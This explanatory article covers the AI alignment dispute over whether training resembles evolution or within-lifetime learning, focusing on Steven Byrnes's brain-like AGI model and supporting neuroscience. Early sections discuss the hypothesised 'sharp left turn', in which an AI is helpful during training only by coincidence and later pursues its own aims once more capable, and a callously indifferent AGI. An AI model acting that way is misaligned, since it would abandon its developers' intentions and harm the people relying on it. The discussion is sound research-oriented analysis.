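# Brain-like AGI and the Dispute over Evolution and Lifetime Learning

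## What is the argument about evolution and lifetime learning?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether training an AI is more like evolution or within-lifetime learning. Evolution changes a species' genomes through natural selection over many generations, while within-lifetime learning is everything that one brain learns between birth and death. The dispute belongs to the study of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. It mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could figure out how to do almost anything that capable people can do. Nobody can inspect the motives of a future AI, so researchers look at humans, the best-documented case of a general intelligence acquiring motives. They disagree about which part of that history to learn from.

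### One process inside another

The AI researcher Quintin Pope compares evolution with lifetime learning in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). In an ordinary animal species, the members of each generation learn throughout their lives, and what they learned is lost when they die. Some leave more offspring than others, so the mix of traits in the species shifts slightly, and the next generation starts learning from scratch.

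One step of evolution therefore contains whole lifetimes of learning. To put a number on this, Pope supposes that a human brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates per person before natural selection has taken a single step. The two-per-second figure is a guess that he considers conservative, but the gap is so wide that a guess ten times too high would hardly matter. (Humans also have culture, which carries part of each generation's knowledge past death. That complicates any argument about how suddenly human abilities took off.)

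The processes also differ in what they favour. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies passed on through relatives. A child and a full sibling each share about half of a person's genes, so saving a sibling's life can count for roughly as much as having a child. Fitness depends on future generations, so a brain cannot measure it when making a decision.

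The brain has a set of innate drives. Steven Byrnes, whose view of the dispute is the main subject here, gives two examples in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Injury causes pain, which discourages whatever led to the injury. Sugar on the tongue encourages whatever led to it, more strongly when the person is hungry. Both drives tended to raise fitness in the conditions where they evolved, but neither requires the animal to have any notion of fitness. Someone who discovers ice cream learns to come back for more without any signal about how many descendants they will have.

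### How AI training works

Most modern AI systems are neural networks: large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and the output is noise. Gradient descent is the standard method for improving on that. Developers choose a formula, the loss, that measures how bad the network's output is. A computer then works out, for every weight, how a slight change would affect the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

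new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

Then it repeats the calculation many times on more data. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and it is hard to work out from the finished weights.

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. The network receives an enormous amount of text and predicts, at each point, the next word or piece of a word. The loss is high wherever the network gave a low probability to what the writer wrote. A network that predicts well can continue a text much as a person would.

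Reinforcement learning needs no human example to copy. The system acts, a reward function scores how good or bad the outcome is, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that preceded good scores more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models after pretraining, with scores from human ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In the brain, the innate drives serve as the reward function.

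*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) gives a small example of an agent that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. It involves two algorithms. One plays the game, taking in the pixels on the screen and putting out a sequence of moves. The other is the learning algorithm, probably some form of gradient descent, which keeps editing the first so that it tends to play better.

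Suppose the reward function adds 10 points for each dot eaten and subtracts 500 when a ghost catches the player. The player's moves are random at first. Eventually it happens to go down a corridor full of dots, and the update makes those moves a little more likely in similar positions. After enough games, it clears whole mazes. The reward function is still a few lines of code outside the player, which contains only the habits and judgments that those lines happened to reinforce.

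The worry about alignment arises because training puts pressure on a system's behaviour only in the situations that come up during training. If the dots in every training maze lay thickest in the corners, a player drawn to dots and a player drawn to corners would earn nearly the same score, so training could produce either one. The difference would show only in a new maze with empty corners. Predicting what a system will do in new situations is a separate problem, and it is much harder when those situations include technologies that nobody has invented yet. The analogies with nature are attempts to make an educated guess.

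### Why the choice of analogy matters

The human mind developed through two layers, evolution and lifetime learning. Training an AI to play Pac-Man also involves two layers, which can be matched to the human ones in two different ways.

In the evolutionary version of the analogy, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, the trained player to a human being, and the game score to inclusive genetic fitness. Byrnes prefers to match the program's source code, including its learning algorithm and reward function, with the human genome. The training run then corresponds to a human lifetime, and the trained player to an adult. Evolution corresponds to the engineers' work of writing the code, which happens outside the training run.

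The evolutionary version of the argument leads to a gloomy forecast, and contraception is the standard illustration. Throughout the history of life, natural selection favoured only genetic fitness. Yet apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, as Nate Soares (2022) points out in *A central AI alignment problem*. Apes cannot reason about fitness. Humans can, but they invented condoms rather than adopting fitness as their goal. Most people who learn what natural selection favours feel no obligation to pursue it.

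If gradient descent shapes an AI the way natural selection shaped people, then a developer who trains an AI to be helpful may get one that is helpful only by coincidence. During training, the AI would get what it wants by being helpful. Later, with more ability and more options, it could get what it wants without being helpful. This could happen even if the AI understood exactly what its developers meant, just as people can understand evolution and still use contraception.

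Comparing AI training with what a person learns in a lifetime suggests a more hopeful forecast. A child whose family and friends respond warmly to kindness often grows into an adult who is kind even in situations the parents never foresaw and when nobody is there to approve. The child has learned a value quite close to the one the adults were trying to teach. Contraception shows that people do not pursue genetic fitness, but on this comparison it is much weaker evidence about AI, because genetic fitness was never the signal their brains learned from.

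That is a reason for hope but far from a guarantee. Some children grow up cruel despite good parents. More importantly, good parenting builds on drives that humans are ordinarily born with, which make them enjoy other people's company and welcome their approval. An AI trained by reinforcement learning has whatever reward function its programmers gave it. One can therefore accept that training resembles a lifetime and still expect it to go badly, which is roughly Byrnes's view.

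### The three positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the most pessimistic use of the evolutionary analogy. They predict a transition, which Soares named the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review of the pair's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises an older version of the MIRI story, in which an AI rapidly improves itself and its values warp beyond recognition in the process. Soares does not think that self-improvement is necessary, noting that humans have far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He also said in advance that language models' skill at answering moral questions would not reassure him, since knowing what people value is different from being motivated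 by it. The distinction is fair, but it makes his position hard to test before the transition arrives, which he acknowledges and calls inconvenient.

Shard theory takes human learning as its model. Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, developed it in 2022 with Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and was formed by past reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which the brain registers as a reward. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell a joke or to spend time with the friend. With repetition, something like a friendship shard forms and influences decisions that involve friends. Daniel Filan, introducing Pope on the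 podcast AXRP (2023), described the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Part of the theory's appeal is that researchers can study this kind of learning and even experiment on it, because, as *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) notes, people are learning values all the time. They mostly can't do the same with the selection pressures on human ancestors. Pope is also far more hopeful than Soares that good behaviour will continue as ability increases.

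Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution works too differently from the likely training of an AGI to teach many detailed lessons about it. On the outlook for AGI he is closer to Soares, and describes himself as mostly pessimistic. He writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI built on the brain's broad design, which would be a planning agent that never stops learning and is trained by a reward function. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety"* (2026) argues that all human desires, including the desire for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function in the brain. Programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function into its source code. Byrnes expects the wrong one to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to human welfare, and he says that nobody yet knows the right one. He writes that his main reason for expecting ruthless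 AI does not apply perfectly to the language models of 2026.

Byrnes came to neuroscience and AI from physics. He has a doctorate in physics from the University of California, Berkeley, and worked as a physicist in universities and industry, according to his Foresight Institute profile. He writes in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* that he began studying AGI safety in 2019, at first in his free time and later on grants. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit. Much of his work appears as posts on the forum LessWrong, where his author page lists twenty between December 2025 and August 2026, most of them about AI.

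The argument is largely the position of one man, Byrnes, who has called himself "arguably the only person on Earth" working on the alignment of one particular brain-inspired design, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. His claims about the brain draw on a large scientific literature, and neuroscientists can check them individually. The reasoning from those claims to a forecast about AGI is much more his own, so finding the same conclusion in a dozen of his posts doesn't give it independent support.

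Byrnes has some allies, especially on the neuroscience. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, praises him for recasting the whole brain as two interacting systems, one that learns and one that steers the learning. Marblestone had separately proposed a related idea in 2016, three years before Byrnes took up the subject. He proposed that evolution had given the brain many specialised cost functions, the counterparts of a neural network's loss, which might train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs.

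## How do genes and experience divide the work of making values?

Byrnes calls the two systems in his model the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem, and sorts brain regions between them by whether they start life with any useful content. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he estimates that more than 90% of the human brain starts with none. This portion includes the cortex, the folded outer layer used for perceiving and reasoning, as well as the hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. These regions make up most of the Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem is the remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem at the base of the brain. Genes build most of its circuits in working order.

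The Learning Subsystem learns from scratch, like a neural network that starts with random weights. At first its output might only make a limb twitch. The genome still specifies the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast connections change. On this view, a baby is born with the machinery for learning a language but doesn't know any words.

The Steering Subsystem is more like ordinary software. *Two subsystems*, a chapter that Byrnes revised in January 2026, compares its contents with the rules in a company's tax program, which might attach a particular form to every return from California or Texas. The innate rules are about as specific. When the body is cold, the skin gets goosebumps. When an animal is underfed, it feels hungry, finds food more rewarding, grows more slowly, becomes less fertile, and feels less pain. Some rules bypass learning altogether.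 Mice apparently have a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The shape is often a diving bird, so a mouse that had to learn this response by trial and error would usually be killed the first time it failed to run.

### What passes between the two subsystems

The senses provide some of the feedback that corrects the Learning Subsystem's mistakes. The cortex constantly predicts what the senses will pick up next and uses its errors to improve its picture of the world, as in the pretraining of a language model. A child who expects a wooden block to bounce will find out otherwise without anyone's approval or disapproval. But sights and sounds alone can only teach the child what is likely to happen, not which outcomes are better.

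That information comes from the Steering Subsystem as reward. Byrnes uses these rewards to explain why humans and squirrels learn such different things with broadly similar learning algorithms. In his example, which he admits is oversimplified, the human brainstem might send a reward for gaining social status, and the squirrel's for burying nuts in autumn. Game-playing programs are a clearer example, since the same learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on the reward function and the data.

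Signals also travel the other way. Suppose a woman sitting downstairs feels cold, and her cortex produces the thought of going upstairs to put on a sweater. (Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, including perceptions and plans.) Learned predictors called Thought Assessors take in this activity and produce a scorecard. One entry estimates how good the thought is overall, and others estimate whether it will lead to things like eating, pain or goosebumps.

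The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with direct information from the body, such as temperature and hunger, to produce a single signal of how good or bad the thought is overall. Byrnes calls this signal valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can start to control her muscles. If it is negative, the thought fades and another takes its place. In this case she gets up and climbs the stairs.

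The walk to get the sweater takes perhaps thirty seconds, and she feels no warmer until she puts it on. If valence depended only on what her body could already detect, she would have no reason to keep climbing. In Byrnes's account, a learned prediction keeps her going. The Steering Subsystem usually has no evidence of its own about how a plan will turn out, so it passes the Thought Assessor's estimate through unchanged. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits detect the warmth and override the estimate, and the difference between the two corrects the Thought Assessor.

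### How a taste becomes a want

The standard mathematics for learning such predictions is temporal-difference learning. Conventional methods compare a prediction with the eventual outcome. Richard Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, introduced methods that compare each prediction with the next one, so that learning can begin before the outcome arrives. Simple algorithms of this general kind explain many aspects of how animals learn to expect reward and punishment, according to *Learning to predict*, a chapter of a neuroscience textbook. The central quantity is the reward prediction error:

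δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation that the learner was just in, and s′ is the one that followed. V(s) is the value of the first situation, meaning the learner's current estimate of how much reward lies ahead from there, and V(s′) is the same for the second. The reward that arrived during the step is r. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The error δ (delta) is positive when things go better than expected, negative when they go worse, and zero when there is no surprise. The learner then adjusts its estimate:

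new V(s) = old V(s) + α × δ

The learning rate α (alpha) determines how far one surprise moves the estimate. The online textbook chapter *Temporal Difference Learning* gives typical settings of 0.01 to 0.5 for α and 0.9 to 0.99 for γ.

For example, a grandfather takes a girl who has never eaten sweets to a shop and buys her one. In the first situation she sees the shop, and in the second she holds the sweet. Eating it gives a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. All values start at 0, and nothing more happens after she eats the sweet.

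On the first visit, seeing the shop leads to a situation that still has a value of 0, so the shop's value doesn't change. When she then eats the sweet, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of having a sweet in her hand rises to 0.5. On the second visit, seeing the shop leads to a situation that is now worth 0.5. The error at that step is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the shop's value rises to 0.25, even though seeing it brings no reward itself. When she eats the second sweet, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value of having a sweet in her hand rises to 0.75.

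| After visit | Value of sweet in hand | Value of shop in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.6875 |

With more visits both values approach 1. By now she tugs at her grandfather's hand when the shop comes into view. Her genes gave her a response to sugar on the tongue, and her desire to go to the shop grew out of that response and her experience. The desire can also shrink. If the fifth sweet turned out to be wax, the error would be 0 + 0 − 0.9375, and the value of having a sweet in her hand would fall by half.

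Byrnes thinks the brain uses a variation on this rule. In the textbook version, value moves back one step per experience, which is far too slow over long periods. A month contains nearly nine million steps of 0.3 seconds, yet people can plan a holiday a month ahead without having taken millions of holidays. He proposes that the brain attaches value to thoughts as well as to sights. The idea "I'm going on holiday" is active both when someone buys the tickets and when they reach the beach, so any value it gains on the beach is available the next time they have the idea. In the same way, the girl can get excited at breakfast if she can think "we're going to the sweet shop today".

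He also suspects that the brain predicts something close to the next real reward or pain, whereas the textbook rule adds up all the later ones. For example, a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. He doesn't think this difference matters much for the overall picture.

### The same drives in another childhood

Suppose the girl has an identical twin who grows up with relatives, far from any shop. A neighbour keeps bees and sometimes gives her honeycomb. Sugar produces the same reward in her brain, and her values update by the same arithmetic. After four visits, the sight of the neighbour's beekeeping veil is worth 0.6875 to her, while a shop window is worth nothing. One twin wants pocket money, and the other wants to stay on good terms with the neighbour. To predict either desire, someone who knew the reward function perfectly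 would still need to know where each girl lived.

The reward function matters just as much. If sugar gave a reward of 0, the first girl could visit the shop every day for a year without the shop's value ever rising (leaving aside other pleasures, such as her grandfather's company). *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* makes a similar point about MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its reward were always 0, it would act at random forever and would not develop goals such as fighting for justice.

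Byrnes extends this to desires that seem to come from reason rather than instinct, such as the desire for freedom that leads a prisoner to go on hunger strike. Any explanation of why the prisoner cares about freedom, and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills, appeals to something else the prisoner cares about, which needs an explanation too. Byrnes concludes that the chain has to end in something that simply feels good or bad because of an innate drive. On his account, the prisoner's hunger and love of freedom both rest on innate drives, which compete much as hunger competes with sleepiness.

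The MuZero example supports the claim that a reinforcement learner needs some reward before it can want anything, but it doesn't show how many innate drives people have or how specific they are. A desire for justice could grow out of a drive specific to fairness, or out of something as general as enjoying other people's approval.

The story of the twins might also overstate the influence of childhood, because people keep learning as adults. Byrnes notes that parents often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home, but the grown child may move to a distant city and find that quite different habits and beliefs suit them better. He likewise expects that, after long enough in the real world, a brain-like AGI's habits would depend on its reward function and what it encountered there, and hardly at all on its early training. *Two paths forward*, another chapter of his series, therefore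 rejects the idea that raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough to make it safe.

### The problem of unlabelled concepts

Genes can specify the whole route that carries signals from the tongue's sugar receptors to the brainstem. Most of what people care about has no receptor. Marblestone, in Asterisk, imagines making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would almost certainly feel ashamed. In Byrnes's model, the unpleasantness of shame has to come largely from the Steering Subsystem, yet nothing in the hypothalamus or brainstem represents "scientist" or "admiration".

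The cortex represents concepts such as "friend" differently in every brain. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes's sketch of how social drives might work, describes a person's knowledge as a vast number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Which neurons come to stand for "friend" depends on how the connections happened to start out and what the person then experienced. The genome was complete before any of this happened, so it can't specify how to wire those particular neurons to a drive. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used for the general puzzle of how symbols connect to what they stand for.

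The difficulty exists even for simple sights. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but genes can't connect the neurons that do so to the circuit for running away, because the position of those neurons is unpredictable. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have a second, mostly innate visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus. He says he would build an AGI the same way, though some writers regard the duplication as clumsy design.

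A second visual system is not enough to explain people's social reactions. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, which Byrnes last revised in March 2025, gives the example of an acquaintance called Rita, whose remark about politics stings because it implies that the listener is stupid. Learning might connect the remark to the hurt feeling, but learning needs a correction signal, and *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* points out that the source of this signal would still be unexplained. The brainstem has no circuits for following a conversation about politics.

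Byrnes concedes that there may be no solution, in which case the cortex doesn't learn from scratch. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, reject learning from scratch and believe that evolution equipped the mind with specialised innate modules. If concepts such as "friend" or "rival" were innate, genes could attach drives to them directly, and much of the difficulty would disappear.

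### How Thought Assessors are meant to solve it

In Byrnes's proposed solution, genes determine which innate signal a Thought Assessor predicts and where in the Steering Subsystem its output goes. Experience determines which patterns of activity in the cortex activate it.

Fear of spiders, for example, involves an innate brainstem circuit that responds to small skittering things. The circuit is crude, so a centipede can trigger it and a motionless venomous spider may not. When it fires, the child's heart races. Meanwhile, the child's cortex has learned to recognise spiders. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the bodily alarm using signals from many neurons in the cortex. Whenever the alarm comes as a surprise, learning strengthens the connections from neurons whose activity would have helped to predict it and weakens the unhelpful ones. After some experience, thinking of a spider is enough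 to activate the assessor, and its output can itself set off the alarm. The child now jumps on hearing that there is a spider behind them, even though the innate circuit has detected nothing and has no representation of the word "spider".

If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the assessor could easily link the alarm to Taylor Swift instead of the spider. Byrnes proposes that the innate detector also pulls attention to the spider, so the person is thinking about it when the assessor learns.

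Assessors can unlearn a fear as well. David Burns, who has written about exposure therapy, describes climbing a tall ladder as a schoolboy to cure his fear of heights. He stood at the top in terror for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes interprets this as an innate circuit eventually shutting off the alarm because nothing was happening, which corrected the assessor. The story fits the model, but it would also fit other explanations of exposure therapy.

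Filial imprinting shows how an innate drive could attach to one particular individual. A gosling follows whatever suitable object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always its mother but can be a boot or a box. In Byrnes's sketch, an innate detector picks out something vaguely mother-like during those hours and trains a dedicated assessor on its detailed appearance. The assessor then stops learning, and its output signals the mother's presence. Because genes can specify the line that carries this output, they can attach a reward to it without containing any description of her. Byrnes says he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply enough to know whether this is correct.

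A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* argues that an assessor for "my child" has to keep learning, because parents go on loving their child as the child's appearance changes. The patterns in the parents' cortex also change as they learn, even if the child stays the same. A frozen assessor like the gosling's would gradually become less accurate. One that never stops learning can follow these changes, but later experience could also attach it to something else.

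Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, which lets young animals practise fighting and fleeing without getting hurt. Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe. Tickling and peekaboo meet that condition for a baby. Each laugh trains an assessor to predict laughter from whatever the cortex was representing. Over the years, the patterns that predict laughter become more abstract, so that a child laughs at a pretend chase and later at a rude joke about a teacher. The innate rule is still the same in an adult who laughs at a tense moment in a meeting.

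Shame is harder to explain because no simple sight or sound reliably marks the moment when another person starts to think less of you, so it is less obvious what could train the assessor. Byrnes guesses that thinking about other people produces a brief, involuntary echo of what they seem to feel, and that innate circuits respond to the echo. He is much less sure of this part. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes the innate detectors and the learned predictors as "rock-solid" in his own mind, but calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Marblestone, who is sympathetic, also says the hypotheses are not fully worked out as biology or as algorithms.

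Even if the assessors work as described, they pass on very little of what a person is thinking. An assessor for salivation can send the same signal for a restaurant menu and a bakery window, and the Steering Subsystem receives only that signal. An innate drive can therefore respond to a complicated idea only through the simple reactions that the idea helps to predict. Fear and food have obvious reactions, but it is hard to say which reaction would single out deception.

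### What people inherit when they inherit disgust

Everyday words for emotions blur the line between what people inherit and what they learn. Byrnes distinguishes the disgust reaction from the concept of disgust. The reaction is a partly involuntary set of muscle movements and the feelings that go with them, and he considers it innate. The concept is part of a person's learned picture of the world and differs somewhat between individuals and cultures. Byrnes has heard that there are two disgust reactions, with different facial expressions, which English speakers group under one word. If so, the grouping is learned, although both reactions are innate.

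The remaining part is the triggers, which are the situations, beliefs and expectations that set off the reaction. If a man announces that he is about to lick his armpit, his listeners may feel disgusted before he moves. They must first understand the sentence, and a Thought Assessor must have already learned to associate such thoughts with disgust. Byrnes therefore counts such triggers as learned. But the brainstem also receives tastes and smells directly, so a foul taste can cause disgust without any learning.

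Food aversions show how closely genes and experience can combine. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating mushrooms may find them revolting for years, even if a winding mountain road caused the sickness. The person learns this aversion through an inherited rule by which the brain links nausea to tastes from a few hours earlier, roughly how long a toxic food takes to make an animal ill.

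## What evidence supports this picture of the brain?

Most of the direct evidence comes from mice, songbirds and flies, because researchers can switch individual groups of brain cells on and off in these animals. Marblestone gathers much of it in Asterisk and describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details" but supported by neuroscience.

In 2016 Marblestone, with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, proposed that the brain uses many specialised cost functions, which change as the animal grows up. One of their examples is a computer model of infant vision by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012). The model has an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move. In a baby's surroundings the mover is often a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands from these events. Because people tend to look towards their hands, it can then use hands, along with an innate face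 detector, to learn to work out where someone is looking. The model shows that a crude innate signal could lead to a sophisticated ability, but it does not show that babies learn this way.

Byrnes's model is more specific about anatomy. It places the innate teaching signals mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so neuroscientists can look for them there.

### Where the brain's cell types are

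If genes build the Steering Subsystem circuit by circuit but supply the cortex mainly with a learning algorithm, then the Steering Subsystem should need more cell types than the cortex. Several atlases of the mouse brain published in December 2023 provide data to test this prediction. Researchers measured which genes were active in millions of cells and grouped similar cells into clusters, which serve as cell types.

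The atlas that Marblestone cites is *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, by Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023). They analysed 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice and found 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. The midbrain was the most diverse region, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem.

*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,322 clusters. The three groups of neurons that come mainly from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain 3,875 of them, or 73%. This is a rough and somewhat high estimate of those regions' share, because the groups include some cells from neighbouring regions and the cerebellum. The excitatory neurons of the cortex and hippocampus account for only 517 clusters, although these two regions take up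 far more space.

However, the result depends on how finely one divides the types. The many types in the hypothalamus and brainstem tend to resemble each other, while the cortex has fewer types, which differ more from each other. The same three groups still have 69% of the atlas's 338 subclasses, which are broader than types, but they have just under half (16) of its 34 classes, the broadest category.

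*Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) examined each cell's 50 nearest neighbours and found that cell types were more mixed in the brainstem even at that scale. This suggests that the brainstem doesn't have more types merely because it consists of many small, distinct regions.

All this is what we would expect if Byrnes's model were right, but it is fairly weak evidence for it. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, temperature, sleep and hormones, so they might need many cell types whether or not the model is right. We also can't infer much from the counts about whether the cortex starts without content, since genes could in principle wire a few cell types into a very specific pattern.

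### Circuits for company and mating

Experiments on particular drives are more informative because they can test what a circuit does. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied something like loneliness in mice. They housed adult females alone for up to five days, then reunited them with their former cagemates. Mice that had been isolated longer spent more time interacting afterwards. About an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

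In one small part of the hypothalamus, some neurons were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when it had company. Liu and colleagues engineered these neurons to respond to light. Switching them on made mice that lived in a group seek more contact. The mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, which suggests the activity was unpleasant. Switching the neurons off after isolation reduced the rebound in social contact. This is close to what Byrnes means by an innate drive, because a specific circuit makes isolation feel bad and company relieves it.

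The need also varied between strains of mice. Of six strains, FVB/NJ reacted most strongly to isolation. These mice go blind, but a version of the strain with restored vision reacted just as strongly, so some other genetic difference had apparently increased their need.

In a related study, *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) stimulated certain hypothalamic neurons in male mice. The mice then mounted other mice and even three-dimensional dummies. The mounting depended on touch but not on sight. The lonely mice also needed touch to tell that they had company.

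Touch is easy for the theory to explain, because the body can send a touch signal to the Steering Subsystem without using learned concepts. But people can also feel lonely at a crowded party or comforted by a letter. Byrnes explains these feelings with Thought Assessors, which neither experiment was designed to find.

### How a finch judges its own song

Birdsong comes closer to the problem of learned concepts. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises until his own song resembles it. He isn't rewarded with food for singing a note well, and the notes aren't good or bad in themselves, so his brain has to get its teaching signal from somewhere else.

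Much of the research concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger. When an animal gets food or juice, the firing of some dopamine neurons rises and falls much like the reward prediction error δ. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether these neurons do the same for song. While a finch sang, a computer sometimes played a 50-millisecond burst of sound over one syllable, so the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake.

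Of 125 neurons recorded in 26 birds, 17 responded to the errors. On average, their firing fell by 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% when the distortion could have come but didn't. In another test, one syllable was distorted about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Firing rose by 67% when the first syllable was left undistorted, but by only 22% when the second was, as would happen if the bird had learned to expect less of the first. The same sounds had no such effect when the birds heard them without singing, so the neurons were not just reacting to an unpleasant noise.

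Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, then followed six young finches as they practised without interference. They tracked 25 syllables and compared each attempt with the previous 11. For 24 of the 25 syllables, dopamine rose after the attempts that improved most, and for all 25 it fell after those that worsened most. Over the same day, the song tended to move in the direction that had produced more dopamine.

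Marblestone describes the dopamine as tracking closeness to the tutor's song, but Kasdin and colleagues mainly measured closeness to the song that the same bird sang as an adult, which is usually similar. They also found more dopamine when an attempt included an element of the tutor's syllable that the bird was starting to pick up. They note that proving dopamine causes the learning would require manipulating dopamine in young birds.

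These results matter for Byrnes's model because the genome can't contain a particular tutor's song, so the reward for a good note must depend on something the bird has learned. Marblestone thinks the brain first trains something like a Thought Assessor to assess how well a note matches the bird's memory of the song, then uses that assessment to train the singing.

He may be right, but nobody knows where the memory is stored or how the brain makes the comparison. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, studied cortex-like areas that send signals to the dopamine neurons, so regions that learn may help compute the reward. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) also treats the finch as having to construct an internal reward function. If so, evolution may have written only part of the reward function, a rule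 like "copy the song you memorised", while experience filled in what counts as success.

The signal also changes with what the bird is trying to do. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) found that responses to song errors shrank by about half when a male sang to a female, while her calls during his song triggered dopamine. The song-error signals reliably reached a region specialised for singing but rarely a neighbouring region that handles other behaviour. This fits Marblestone's 2016 proposal that different brain areas learn from different signals.

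Dopamine seems to do more than signal how good a performance was, though. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found bursts of dopamine at the start of song sequences. When they suppressed dopamine signalling at those moments in adult birds, the song gradually deteriorated.

Some similar evidence comes from mammals. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice* that dopamine neurons gradually refine how mice retrieve pups. But retrieving a pup, like copying a song, is much simpler than wanting an admired colleague's respect.

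### Many teaching signals in a fly

Byrnes's model needs many separate teaching signals, perhaps hundreds or thousands, to train the Thought Assessors. The fruit fly has a small version of this arrangement. Its mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, has 15 compartments. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body* (2014) identifies 20 types of dopamine neuron, each of which reaches only one or two compartments. The same smell can therefore acquire different associations in different compartments.

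The true number may be higher than 20. *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila* (2020) examines the 20 neurons that serve one compartment and divides them into five subtypes. Some help the fly remember sugar, and others help it revise a memory.

Evolution can produce a learning system with many separate teaching signals, as it did in the fly. Marblestone takes the fly's system as a hint that the arrangement is ancient. But fly and human brains are very different, and Byrnes expects most human Thought Assessors to be in the striatum and related structures. Researchers can find out whether they are there only by studying mammals.

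### Innate behaviour and the early cortex

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genomes rather than to clever learning algorithms. A spider can hunt soon after hatching, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. Zador points out that the genome is far too small to list every connection in a human brain. He concludes that genes contain compact rules for wiring the brain, and that evolution has selected rules that produce useful behaviour and rapid learning.

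Byrnes can accept much of this. His Steering Subsystem contains many innate behaviours, and a foal's first steps may need little from its cortex. Zador's examples are a strong objection to the idea that animals learn everything, but Byrnes doesn't believe that they do. The examples are a problem for him only if useful innate wiring extends to the regions he says learn from scratch.

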